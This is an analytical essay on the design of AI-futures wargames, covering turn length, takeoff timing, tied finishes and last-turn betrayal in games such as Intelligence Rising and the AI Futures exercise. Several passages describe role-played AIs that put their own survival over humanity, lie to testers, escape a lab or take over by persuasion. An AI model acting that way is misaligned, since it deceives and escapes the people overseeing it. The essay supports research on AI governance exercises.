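The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster than in their own median forecasts because they wanted players to leave thinking that progress might be quicker than they had assumed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that a short timeline is also practical, since it keeps the geopolitical situation fairly familiar. Players can imagine an American and a Chinese president in 2033, but if AGI arrived in 2070, someone would first have to invent that year's countries, alliances and leaders.

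In 2020 Avin and colleagues listed the fast timeline among the game's limitations, because experts disagreed widely about when or whether such AI would arrive. They defended the choice by arguing that role-play is good at exploring large and uncertain changes, that a faster story is more exciting, and that leaders would need to prepare if the changes did come within decades. They told players about the bias in every debrief. The written scenario ought to include the same warning for readers who don't attend the debrief.

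The fast pace was closer to reality than the designers' own estimates. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found "to our chagrin" that the sped-up version had been surprisingly accurate. They note that experts and professional forecasters in a 2022 tournament had also underestimated how well AI would do on standard tests.

This is reassuring about the early part of the game, but it covers only about four years, or two turns, in which a team can complete at most two levels on the assumptions above. Those years can't show whether the tree is too slow between there and AGI, which is where a fast takeoff would happen. The designers were also judging their own game, though they did report one clear error. They had put big firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft at the centre, while start-ups developed the most innovative AI. A tree can therefore get the pace about right and still be wrong about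 who develops the technology.

### A schedule written in advance

The AI Futures exercise takes its pace from a published forecast, *AI 2027*, in which the milestones between an AI that outperforms human programmers and superintelligence come within months of one another, all in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, told the national security publication Lawfare that, in the forecast, AI agents that are superhuman at coding appear early in the year and speed up research until AI can carry out the whole cycle of AI research by itself.

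The exercise opens in April 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, an American company has just built the superhuman coder, and China has stolen a copy and is running it. The organisers start there because it is the last point in their forecast that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They think major governments are unlikely to intervene before then and will consider extreme measures afterwards, so the players' choices begin to matter at this point.

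Adler, who played the AI, says its abilities, including its ability to train still more powerful systems, rose at the pace of the AI 2027 forecast. With superintelligence due by the end of 2027, the players have eight or nine months of game time. That allows about three turns of three months each or up to nine turns of one month each. Nine turns would take four and a half hours to play, which is longer than the four-hour session.

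The organisers leave the AI's goals to chance. Adler rolled dice at the start and got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity. In another session, the player running the AI drew its goals from a set that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. This lets the organisers see how the same takeoff goes with AIs that have different goals. They could also draw one of several schedules for the AI's progress before each session, which would show whether the players' strategies work only at one speed.

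A schedule that raises the AI's abilities each round can also take them beyond those of the person playing it. Adler points out that the AI he played was soon supposed to be cleverer than he was, and that a real superintelligence would probably have come up with better plans than his. Unless the facilitator compensates for this gap, the late rounds will tend to understate what a superintelligence could do.

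The schedule seems to be a default that players can change. In one version of the exercise, similar to a scenario called "Plan A", the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. Most runs still end in superintelligence, so ordinary groups of players either can't stop the schedule or don't try hard enough.

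The facilitator needs a way to revise the schedule when players disrupt it. In one session, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. A fixed date for a milestone doesn't account for such a loss. One solution is to write down what each milestone depends on. If progress is proportional to computing power, losing half of it moves a milestone from four months away to eight. The assumption is crude, but players can see it and plan around it.

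Other games fix the schedule more firmly. Smith and colleagues report that in RAND's Two Moonshots the organisers supply the AI developments, so the players can only respond. Another wargame has three turns of 6 to 12 months and jumps ahead several years after each one to allow for new AI capabilities and hardware. Players in such a game may govern well during their turns but have no influence over the years in which AI changes most.

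### The most likely story and the middle of the range

The AI 2027 timetable describes the single scenario its authors considered most likely. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the real future would probably differ from it in many ways, and that with unlimited time the team would have written a range of scenarios.

*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why the single most likely story may be too fast. Real events will include surprises, which can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. Any particular surprise is unlikely, so the most likely story leaves them all out. MIRI therefore places the loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the most likely story, but around 2030 or 2031 in the median one.

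Suppose, as an invented example, that ten different events, such as a war over Taiwan or a strict new law, could each delay AI by a year, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 35 per cent, so the story with no delays is far more likely than any other single story. The story in which only the Taiwan war happens, for instance, has a chance of about 4 per cent. But there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten events happens, so most futures are slower than the most likely one.

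A game that always assumes smooth progress gives players practice in the fastest part of the range. This suits an exercise meant to prepare people for an emergency, but it is a poor way to estimate how much time governments will have. A designer who wants both could roll for delays during play, or prepare a slower schedule that reaches superintelligence around 2030. At three months a turn, the slower schedule's three extra years would add twelve turns, or six hours, so the designer would have to lengthen the early turns or start the game at a later date.

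### Starting nine months before superintelligence

The opening date affects the result as much as the pace does, because it determines which decisions the players inherit. For example, the AIs easily won "Optimal China", a session of the AI Futures exercise in which the Chinese government is competent, very worried about AI, and wants to avoid both a catastrophe and American dominance. The companies, the safety researchers and Europe behave roughly as the organisers expect them to in reality.

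A player who wrote about the session gave two reasons for China's failure, one of which was its weak bargaining position. The United States had more computing power and could win the race without a deal, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China had little to offer a government that didn't care about that risk. When the United States proposes a pause, as in Plan A, it has the stronger position, because China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the Plan A game, China couldn't even get economic partners such as Brazil to back its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the Americans.

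The other reason was that the game began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. China's main weakness was a shortage of computing power, and nobody can build a chip factory and fill data centres with its output in nine months. China could put all its resources into closing the gap and still be far behind when superintelligence arrived. A coalition of worried countries would also take time to assemble. By April 2027 the remaining options were mostly quick ones, such as threats, sabotage and an emergency deal.

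Kokotajlo agreed that China was in a rough situation, but thought China could have played more boldly. He wanted to try again with a China that pushed hard for a deal early. If he is right, the players missed an option that was still open despite the late start. Another session from the same date would test his view. To find out how much the late start mattered, the organisers would need to give the same China an extra year or two.

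The organisers' reason for starting in April 2027 is also weaker for this version. They expect no major government to intervene before then, which may be reasonable for the governments they consider realistic. But a Chinese government as alarmed and capable as the one in "Optimal China" would hardly have waited until nine months before superintelligence to start building computing power and looking for allies. The players took over a country that had been passive until then, as in the real-world forecast, and had to make up for the lost years. A designer who changes what a government wants also needs to change its opening position.

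The player also noticed that the AIs could in effect take over by persuasion quite early, when they were very persuasive but not yet superhumanly so, because by then every important person needed an AI adviser. But the player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive. A schedule therefore has to set when each ability arrives, as well as how capable AI is overall. Players face a different crisis if AI becomes persuasive three months before it can run a factory than if the order is reversed.

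### A forecast that draws on games, and games that draw on the forecast

The AI Futures Project says it drew on experience from more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people when writing AI 2027. The exercise now opens at a point in the AI 2027 story and follows its pace. Because the scenario and the exercise depend partly on each other, neither provides independent support for the other.

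This circularity affects some claims more than others. The timetable was also based on independent forecasts by the forecasting company FutureSearch of when advanced AI would arrive and how fast takeoff would be. The players had no way to measure how fast AI research can go, so the exercises probably contributed more to the parts of AI 2027 about governments and companies. The pace of the exercise is therefore an input, and a session that reaches superintelligence by December 2027 adds no evidence that the real world will. What the players do at that pace is better evidence, but it is less independent if they have read AI 2027 and arrive knowing how presidents and AI companies are supposed to behave.

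The timetable has spread to other games. Contrary Research set Contrary Sim in a world inspired by AI 2027, where an AI model is stolen in early 2027 and AGI is publicly declared in the middle of the year, and tells players that their actions will change this trajectory. The animal advocates in Warsaw played an adaptation of the AI Futures exercise. If players in all three games conclude that they have only months to act, that mostly reflects the forecast the games share and should not be counted as three separate findings.

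Intelligence Rising has its own feedback loop through its facilitators. The same three people helped design the game, ran the 43 sessions and drew the lessons from them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that such facilitators steer the story, both openly and unintentionally. They also say that running the game made them much more worried about an AI race leading to war. A worried facilitator is presumably a little more likely to rule that a blockade escalates, and the next group of players will see the result.

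## Whether long turns hide fast takeoff and sudden jumps

Players can govern a fast takeoff only if they can make decisions while it is under way. If they make decisions only at the start of each turn, a takeoff that lasts *D* months contains *D*/*L* decision points on average, where *L* is the turn length in months.

Suppose a takeoff lasts nine months and is equally likely to begin in any month. In a game with two-year turns, where players decide every other January, the takeoff includes a decision only if it begins in the nine months leading up to one of those Januaries. That is true of nine starting months out of 24, so players get one decision in three takeoffs out of eight and none in the other five. With six-month turns, half of all takeoffs contain one decision and half contain two. With three-month turns, every takeoff contains three.

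Turn length also determines how soon players can respond to a problem. If one arises at a random moment, they wait half a turn on average. With two-year turns, the average wait is twelve months, which is longer than the whole takeoff.

| Turn length | Average decision points in a 4-month takeoff | Average decision points in a 9-month takeoff | Average wait before players can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
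| 2 years | 0.17 | 0.375 | 12 months |
| 6 months | 0.67 | 1.5 | 3 months |
| 3 months | 1.33 | 3 | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 4 | 9 | 2 weeks |

Whether long turns hide a fast takeoff depends on when the takeoff starts and ends, and people disagree about that. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen, an AI forecaster, lists takeoff speed among the widely used concepts he thinks are bad, because he finds it very unclear. In the AI Futures exercise, it takes roughly nine months to get from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. Someone who counted from when AI first noticeably sped up research to when it had transformed the economy might call the same events a three-year takeoff, which would contain 1.5 decision points at two years a turn. A designer should therefore name the two events that start and end the takeoff, and count the decisions between them.

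Even slower change can be too fast for long turns. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, a century of technological progress could take a decade. They expect this even if AI software doesn't improve itself in a feedback loop and computing power stops growing. At that pace, a two-year turn would contain twenty years of progress, and each government in Intelligence Rising would have two actions to respond to it.

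### What players lose between decisions

Suppose a turn covers 2029 and 2030, and a nine-month takeoff begins in March 2029. In April, an AI system lies to its testers. In reality, the American government could order inspections in June, read the findings in August and then decide whether to halt the next training run. China could offer a pause in September or attack a data centre in October. In the game, the teams choose their actions in January 2029, before the takeoff begins, and can't choose again until January 2031, 13 months after it has produced superintelligence.

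Acting on a warning takes one decision, but ordering inspections and halting the training run only if they find something takes two, because the government has to see the findings first. An exchange in which the United States halts its companies, China reacts and the United States answers takes three, because neither side can react to a choice until the next turn. In a nine-month takeoff, three-month turns leave just enough room for that exchange, while six-month turns leave room for the inspections and the later halt in only half of cases. With two-year turns, players can do little except ban something in advance or live with the result, so the game will tend to make cautious, step-by-step policies look useless.

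Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that governments may struggle to control advanced AI if they wait for a "warning shot", an accident that alarms people but isn't catastrophic. They also suspect that governments which act firmly at first will become complacent and pay attention again only after such an accident. A game with two-year turns can't test either idea if the accident and the disaster fall within the same turn. Players would conclude that the warning did no good, even though they had no chance to act on it.

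However, some real leaders might not get a decision either. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that AI research has become much more secretive, so people outside the companies may have a limited or mistaken picture of it. If a company hid its takeoff, a foreign government might first hear of it after it was over, much as players do in a two-year turn. Meanwhile, the company's leaders would be making important choices every week. Long turns are therefore least realistic for the players who know the most about the takeoff, and a designer who can add only a few decisions should give them to the company and the AI.

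### How steady growth comes to look like a jump

Long turns can also make steady progress look like a series of sudden jumps. If an ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) in a turn of *L* months, and players see all of that growth at once at the next briefing.

AI capability can jump a long way in a single turn. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models direct AI research. On eight research tasks, a model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent always carried them out. The best model needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same score. By this measure, the efficiency of leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would double in a three-month turn and grow 256-fold in a two-year turn.

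| What Jaffe and Sherburn measured | Doubling time | Growth in a 3-month turn | Growth in a 2-year turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research efficiency since December 2025, best estimate | 3.0 months | 2-fold | 256-fold |
| The same, fast end of the 95% range | 1.7 months | 3.4-fold | about 18,000-fold |
| The same, slow end of the 95% range | 5.0 months | 1.5-fold | 28-fold |
| Research efficiency before December 2025 | 14 months | 1.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
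| Quality of the final result, 2023 to 2026 | 14.6 months | 1.2-fold | 3.1-fold |

The figure of 256 is too uncertain to use as a forecast, because the fast trend is less than a year old and the margin of error over two years is enormous. The size of the step also depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration in the quality of the models' final results, because a model can match an expert much sooner without ending up much further ahead. A briefing could therefore present the same progress as a 256-fold gain or a threefold one, and players would probably be far more alarmed by the larger figure.

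Players can't tell from a large jump between turns how the growth happened. The 256-fold gain might come from eight doublings, one each quarter. Or nothing might change for 21 months, and then a new method might produce the entire gain in the last three. Only the second is a discontinuity, but players get the same two-year briefing in both cases. The difference matters for policy because a government could have noticed the doublings within a quarter or two, but would have had almost no warning of the sudden jump.

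A long turn can also hide a change of pace. Suppose a turn covers 2025 and 2026. At the old rate, research efficiency would grow 3.3-fold over the turn. If the rate changes in December 2025 and the new one holds to the end of 2026, efficiency grows about 35-fold, and more than four fifths of the doublings come in the last 13 months. Players would hear of the 35-fold gain in January 2027. With three-month turns, they could have noticed the faster pace by the spring of 2026.

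Long turns can also make a real jump look smaller. In the earlier example of a hard test, the leap from 55 to 85 per cent was six times the usual yearly gain. Players who see the score only every second year see 40, 50 and 85 per cent, so the last gain is only three and a half times the previous one.

A facilitator can correct these false impressions by putting the figures for every quarter in the briefing. Reading them out takes a minute. Players then know whether there was a smooth rise or a jump, but they still can't go back and respond to it.

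### Why several teams often finish together

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that more than one team often develops radically transformative AI on the final turn of Intelligence Rising. Each of those teams then rolls separately to determine whether its system is safe, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe.

Ties therefore make endings worse. If each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70 per cent with one developer and 34 per cent with three. Anything that artificially produces ties also makes the future look more dangerous.

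Long turns produce ties because they hide short leads. If two companies finish *g* months apart and a turn lasts *L* months, the chance that they finish in the same turn is 1 − *g*/*L*, provided the gap is shorter than the turn. Real leads have been short. In Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, which ranks models by a general measure of capability, the lead among models that don't reason at length before answering passed from OpenAI to Anthropic in February 2024, back to OpenAI in April, to Anthropic again in June and to Google in September. These leads lasted about 6 to 14 weeks. Two companies 14 weeks apart would have an 87 per cent chance of finishing in the same two-year turn, but could not finish in the same three-month turn.

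The dice add to this. Under the 2020 rules, suppose two teams each put six units of talent into the last level of the technology tree. If at least one succeeds that turn, there is an 84 per cent chance that both do. With three units each, the chance is 54 per cent.

Such a tie may hide a long lead. If two teams finish at random moments in a two-year turn, they are eight months apart on average, which is nearly as long as a nine-month takeoff. The leader could have used those months to build something far stronger, make its system safer, or sabotage its rival. In a few minutes, a facilitator could roll for the month in which each team finishes and let the earlier team act before the other finishes.

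Ties can also arise because knowledge spreads. A breakthrough published by a team or an outside laboratory lets several companies try for the top level at once. If one bloc steals another's research while the facilitator is resolving the final turn, both may be able to deploy a system. Theft is probably the more realistic route now that companies publish less. But a real thief would need time and computing power to use the stolen work, whereas in the game the theft and the deployment can happen in the same resolution.

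Knowing that the game is about to end may also contribute, since a team that expects no further turn has little reason to hold its system back.

Teams finish on the last turn mainly because they know when the game ends and the technology tree is deep. They finish together because turns are long and knowledge spreads between teams. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't count the ties or say which of them followed a publication or a theft, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed. But the effect of turn length follows from the rules, whatever the players do. A tie in Intelligence Rising is therefore weak evidence that real AI projects would finish together. The short leads in Epoch AI's figures are better evidence, although they concern public releases in 2024, when a lead of a few weeks mattered much less than it would during a takeoff.

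### Why governments react late

The rules of Intelligence Rising make governments lag behind companies by default, but two-year turns would produce some of the delay anyway.

With two-year turns, a government learns in January 2031 what AI did in 2029 and 2030. It chooses two actions in response, but the companies choose at the same time and start work on the next level. Even a government that responds perfectly to everything it knows is therefore one generation behind, unless it guesses what is coming. It finds out whether its response worked in January 2033, up to four years after the problem began. With three-month turns, the same delay would be six months at most.

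Real governments are slow as well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that cars were in use for about a century before regulation brought death rates close to their lowest level, and that social media went unregulated for over a decade. By that standard, a government that can adopt a policy and carry it out within one turn is very quick. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* criticises The Endgame for having all its factions take the same types of action in the same amount of time. A two-year turn makes governments too slow in an emergency, when a real president could issue an order within days, and often too fast at ordinary legislation.

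Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that some players in government teams concentrate on misinformation, data rules and autonomous weapons even while companies are pursuing radically transformative AI or automating jobs on a large scale. They also find that these players struggle to come up with inventive policies, and that governments which act strongly on safety early sometimes turn to other goals later. Long turns can explain why the right policy arrives late, but not why players choose to work on something else. The sessions are therefore better evidence that governments may pick the wrong problems than that they will act too late.

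Turn length even affects which problems players work on. With two-year turns, the United States holds a presidential election every two turns, so half of all American turns come just before one. American players sometimes spend both actions in such a turn on winning the election. With three-month turns, only four turns in sixteen would fall in the final year of a president's term. A real administration can also campaign and make AI policy at the same time, because different people do the work.

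### Ways to add decisions during a long turn

The simplest remedy is to split the turn. To play a nine-month takeoff in quarters, the facilitator replaces one two-year turn with three turns of three months and one of fifteen months. At half an hour each, the four turns take two hours instead of thirty minutes, so the facilitator has to drop three other turns to keep the game the same length.

A facilitator who plans to split a turn should resolve the teams' research before their policy actions. If the dice show that a company's AI has begun to do most of its research, the facilitator can decide that this happened in March 2029, describe the world up to March and stop. The players haven't heard what happens next, so they have nothing to forget, but they do have to decide which of their two-year plans they had already started by March. Splitting the turn also reveals that something important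 has happened, even if the company meant to keep it secret.

Having later turns cover shorter periods, as *Civilization* does, adds no session time. *Press Your Luck*, a set of rules for a race between corporate and academic AI developers, uses one-year turns but lets players treat later ones as covering shorter and shorter periods. But if each turn still brings the same amount of progress, shortening the periods makes AI progress speed up, so the designer has decided in advance that there will be a takeoff.

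Only some players need to play the extra turns. Perla and Markowitz describe stop-action games, in which the organisers halt play at one level of command while another catches up. In an AI game, the company and the AI could play the nine months in three-month turns while the governments wait. Perla and Markowitz think this method wastes a lot of time, especially for senior players. In a three-hour game, a ninety-minute wait would take up half the playing time, and a minister who had come to practise governing AI would probably leave.

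Interrupts let players stop the clock themselves. *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas* proposes a role-playing game in which the players are AIs and the facilitator runs the rest of the world. To represent how fast they think, the AIs may pause the game at any time, talk for as long as they like and, if they run fast enough, do a year's research in an instant of game time. This represents a takeoff well because the AIs do far more thinking per month than the humans. Nobody sits idle in that game, since all the players are on the same side. But with four rival teams, one ten-minute interrupt each would take 40 minutes, more than a whole turn. Players can also only interrupt for things they know about, so the rule doesn't help against a secret project.

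A conditional order is a quicker substitute. Before the turn, a government might write, "If any company reports that AI is doing most of its research, halt new training runs." The facilitator carries out the order in the month when the condition comes true. This takes a minute or two per team and gives players one response inside the turn. It works best for gradual change, because players have to foresee the event and sudden jumps are the hardest to foresee.

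Injects are also quick. The facilitator might announce halfway through a turn that an AI has escaped from a laboratory, and allow each team one emergency action. If the facilitator only mentions the escape in the next briefing, it adds an event to the game but gives the teams no extra decision. Since the facilitator chose when the warning came and how clear it was, the session can't show whether real warnings would come in time.

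An event-driven clock does the most to solve the problem, because it stops whenever someone has a decision to make. Its drawbacks, described earlier, are that it needs constant adjudication and covers an unpredictable span of years.

Giving players more decisions doesn't always lead to better ones. Perla and Markowitz describe a wargame that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran in 2008, in which the enemy's actions took effect over a long period instead of creating an immediate crisis. The players representing the American military's Africa Command showed more initiative and came up with new approaches, partly because they weren't constantly responding to minor attacks. If a designer breaks up every turn with injects and interrupts, the governments in the game may do nothing but react.

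Some wargame designers accept distorted time. Russell, who designs medieval battle games, argues that it is normal in wargames. The sides move one after the other, although in the battle they moved at roughly the same time, and fighting three turns later may represent something that was happening all along. Russell compares this to a film cutting between scenes. An AI game could borrow the technique by playing the company's nine months first and then going back to March to play the government's. But the government couldn't then stop anything the company had already done. Russell thinks the technique would be inappropriate for several topics, and a takeoff is probably one of them, because so much depends on whether the government acted before or after the company deployed its system.

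### Representing a fast takeoff and assuming one

Shorter turns let players act during a fast takeoff, but they aren't evidence that one is likely. The turns in the AI Futures exercise, for example, are short enough to follow a nine-month takeoff, but that takeoff is built into the schedule, which comes from *AI 2027*.

Intelligence Rising has the opposite limitation. Its technology tree doesn't allow a fast takeoff, so fifty sessions without one would be no evidence against it.

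The assumption matters because takeoff speed shapes much of the story. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario also set in 2027, says that many of the same dynamics would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035. According to the scenario, the course of events depends more on takeoff speed than on the date, and a fast takeoff is still highly plausible. If this is right, a designer who wants to try different assumptions should change the length of the takeoff before changing the year it begins.

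Current evidence doesn't settle which turn length to use. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their newly measured three-month doubling time into a forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. That shift of more than a year and a half is most of a turn in Intelligence Rising. The probability that better research judgment alone would start runaway progress also rose, from 51 to 88 per cent. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive substitution, and it assumes that the recent trend continues and that their eight tasks resemble research at the leading companies.

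A game can also assume a fast takeoff without representing it. For example, the facilitator of a game with two-year turns might announce in a briefing that AI became superintelligent the previous spring. That can be a sensible way to begin a game about the aftermath, including who controls the system and how countries share what it produces. But whoever writes up the scenario should not report that nobody managed to stop the takeoff without explaining that the players had no turn in which to try.

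## What players do when they know the end is near

A last-turn effect is a change in players' behaviour caused by knowing that few or no turns remain. Rivals who expect to meet again have a selfish reason to keep their promises, since each can punish the other's cheating next turn, but that threat disappears on the last turn. If the effect is strong, AI futures games will tend to end with broken treaties and sudden attacks even when nothing in the imagined world would cause them.

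### How an agreement unravels from the last turn

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the American and Chinese teams have agreed to slow AI research, and each secretly decides every turn whether to keep the agreement. Each team scores 3 points that turn if both keep it and 1 if both break it. If only one team breaks it, that team scores 5 and the other scores 0. Whatever the other team does, a team scores more on that turn by cheating. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other team keeps the agreement, and 1 instead of 0 if the other team breaks it.

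Now suppose both teams know the game lasts exactly six turns. On turn six they have no later turns to protect, so both cheat. On turn five they know both will cheat on turn six whatever happens now, so keeping the agreement earns them nothing later, and they cheat on turn five too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to turn one. This argument is called backward induction. If both teams follow it, each ends with 6 points instead of the 18 it would have earned if both had kept the agreement throughout.

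The argument fails if nobody knows which turn is the last. Suppose the game continues after each turn with probability δ. Each team keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, and from then on breaks it every turn. Two teams that keep their word score 3 points a turn each for an average of 1/(1 − δ) turns. A team that cheats now scores 5 points once and then 1 point a turn for the rest of the game, which lasts another δ/(1 − δ) turns on average. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

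3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The agreement can therefore hold if the game is at least as likely to continue as to stop. It may still collapse, because a team that expects the other to cheat does best by cheating too.

### Stopping on a die roll

A facilitator can create this uncertainty by rolling a six-sided die after each turn and ending the game on a 1. The game then lasts six turns on average, the same as the fixed game, but δ is 5/6. A team can expect 18 points if it keeps the agreement and 10 if it cheats at once. Players who reach turn six can still expect five more turns.

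But the length of such games varies widely. About 11 per cent go past turn 12, which takes more than six hours at half an hour a turn. One in six ends after the first turn, before players can react to anything. A compromise is to guarantee four turns, then roll a die after the fourth and every later turn and stop on a 1 or a 2. Once the rolling starts, δ is 2/3, which is still above the threshold.

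| Rule for ending the game | Average length | Ends by turn 3 | Goes past turn 8 | Goes past turn 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always six turns | 6 turns | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Roll after every turn, stop on a 1 | 6 turns | 42% | 23% | 11% |
| Roll from turn 4 onwards, stop on a 1 or 2 | 6 turns | 0% | 13% | 3% |

The room booking usually sets a limit anyway. If players know that the game can't go past turn eight, then in strict theory the unravelling starts from there. Under the compromise rule only about one game in five reaches turn eight, so most groups would never face this. The facilitator can also roll all the dice before the session and keep the result secret. Players face the same odds, and the facilitator knows when to schedule the debrief, but has to avoid giving the ending away by hurrying the story.

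Designers of hobby wargames use similar devices. Brian Train, a designer commenting on Russell's essay *Player-Driven Time Pressures*, calls the problem "End of the World Syndrome" and says he likes to shorten or lengthen his games unpredictably. He first saw this in *Emperor of China*, a 1972 game that ends when a particular card turns up in one of its two decks. Train also describes rules for miniature battles in which the clock moves a somewhat random amount each turn towards a fixed end. An AI game could end in January 2039, with a die roll after each turn to determine whether it had covered one, two or three years. With three years left, players would face a one-in-three chance that the current turn was the last. With one year left, they would know it was the last, so this rule makes the ending less predictable but doesn't always hide it.

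Shorter turns at the end also reduce what a team can gain by cheating. If the final turn covers two years, a team that breaks an agreement gets two years of advantage, and nobody can respond before the game ends. If four half-year turns replace that turn, the other team can respond after six months, unless the cheating happens in the last six months. Backward induction still applies in theory, and splitting any turn makes the session longer.

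### Fixed and random endings in the laboratory

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested the theory on 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They played prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a new anonymous partner in each match. In half of the sessions, everyone knew that a match would last exactly one, two or four rounds. In the other half, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the match continued, with the odds set so that matches also lasted one, two or four rounds on average. Any difference between the two groups should therefore come from the possibility of another round, not from the expected length of the match.

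| Round | Students cooperating when the match has exactly four rounds | Students cooperating when a die ends the match, after four rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 46% |
| 2 | 22% | 41% |
| 3 | 19% | 39% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% |

These figures leave out the first three matches under each rule, when students were still learning. In the fourth and last round of a fixed match, around 10 per cent of students cooperated, about the same as among students who met for a single round. Students in the random matches cooperated more than three times as often in their fourth round. The two groups already differed in the first round, so some students in the fixed matches seem to have anticipated the ending and cheated early. In random matches that reached a twelfth round, 31 per cent of students were still cooperating.

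Dal Bó also tested the threshold with two sets of payoffs. The formula gives a minimum δ of 0.54 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. When the match had an even chance of continuing after each round (δ = 0.5), cooperation was therefore possible in theory only with the second set. Both students cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds with the first set and 19 per cent with the second. People evidently respond to these incentives even if few of them calculate the threshold.

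However, even with a random ending and the highest chance of continuing, three in four, students cooperated only 38 per cent of the time. Ending a game on a die roll removes one reason for betrayal, but players will probably still betray each other often.

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) studied longer fixed matches than Dal Bó did. They reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one in which students played 20 or 30 matches, changing partners between matches. Each match lasted four or eight rounds, and the students knew the length in advance. With experience, they settled on cooperating as long as the other player did, up to some chosen round, and then cheating until the end.

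Cooperation unravelled slowly. In the new experiment's eight-round matches, it lasted about six rounds when students were new to the game and four or five once they had played many matches. A student who expects a partner to cheat in round seven does best by cheating in round six, and the partner can reason the same way, so the first betrayal gradually moves to earlier rounds as they play more matches. But even after 30 matches, the unravelling hadn't reached the first round. By the end of the session, close to 90 per cent of students were cooperating in the first round of an eight-round match when the payoffs most favoured cooperation.

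Embrey and colleagues explain much of the early cooperation by comparing what a player stands to gain from it with what the player risks. To apply their method to the American and Chinese teams in the six-turn game, suppose each team either cheats on every turn or keeps the agreement until the other breaks it. Two trustworthy teams score 18 points each, and two cheats score 6 each. When a trustworthy team meets a cheat, the cheat scores 10 and the trustworthy team scores 5. Keeping the agreement has the higher expected score if the chance that the other team is trustworthy is above one-ninth. With four turns, that chance must be above one-fifth. With only two turns, keeping the agreement never has the higher expected score, because there isn't enough time to recover the loss from trusting a cheat. Shortening a game to two turns therefore removes most of the reason to cooperate, even at the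 beginning.

Players also seem to expect others to behave differently as a known end approaches. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players in another experiment what they thought their partner would do next. The players' beliefs were generally accurate, and they expected play to unfold differently in games with a known end than in games without one. In an AI futures game, suspicion may therefore harm an agreement before anyone has cheated.

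### How far these results apply to role-play

Most people play an AI futures game only once, so they are more like the beginners in these experiments than the veterans. They are unlikely to reason back from turn six to turn one. The laboratory results suggest that agreements can last for much of the game and will come under strain in the final turn or two. With two-year turns, though, the last two turns cover four years, and in a game like Intelligence Rising the most powerful AI appears in those years.

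The size of the effect in these games is hard to predict because they differ from Dal Bó's experiment in several ways. Dal Bó's students gained 12.5 or 17.5 cents each time they cheated and never learned whom they had cheated. In 38 of the 43 Intelligence Rising sessions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, the players came from an existing group, such as a company or a university course. They would see one another again the next day, and the debrief would reveal what each of them had done in secret, which should make them behave better than anonymous students.

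Players lose nothing by wrecking an imaginary world. After four hours of acting responsibly, a player may want to see what happens if China invades, and the last turn is the only chance to find out without having to play through the consequences. Players in laboratory games have a reason to take the last round seriously because money is at stake, but players in an AI futures game may care more about an exciting ending.

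Teams in a role-play also have more options than students in the laboratory experiments, who can only cooperate or cheat. A team can offer inspections, exchange staff or put its computers under joint control, so that an agreement doesn't depend entirely on the threat of punishment next turn. It can also start a war, and the experiments provide no evidence about how often a losing team would do so. They do support the weaker claims that rivals become less cooperative as a known ending approaches, and that hiding the ending helps sustain cooperation.

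### The end of a session of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising sometimes puts players in a situation close to a prisoner's dilemma. After the governments and companies agree on an AI treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the parties have put a lot of effort into verification. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that only a few games produce an agreement to slow the development of radically transformative AI or to develop it jointly. When one does, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually defects.

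A treaty with several parties can fail this way even if most of them are honest. If four teams decide independently and each has an 80 per cent chance of complying, the chance that at least one cheats is 59 per cent. "Usually at least one defection" is therefore compatible with teams that keep their word most of the time.

As noted earlier, talks that begin late in the game usually fail to satisfy both states. A deadline makes talks difficult even for honest negotiators. Each side has a reason to hold back concessions, because an early one may invite a demand for another and waiting seems harmless until time runs out. By then the teams have only a few minutes to write rules for inspecting each other's most secret laboratories. Real diplomats can often extend a deadline, but a facilitator can't continue the game after the room booking ends. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that a good outcome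 was most likely when players recognised the problem early and built trust over several years of game time before negotiating a treaty with strict verification.

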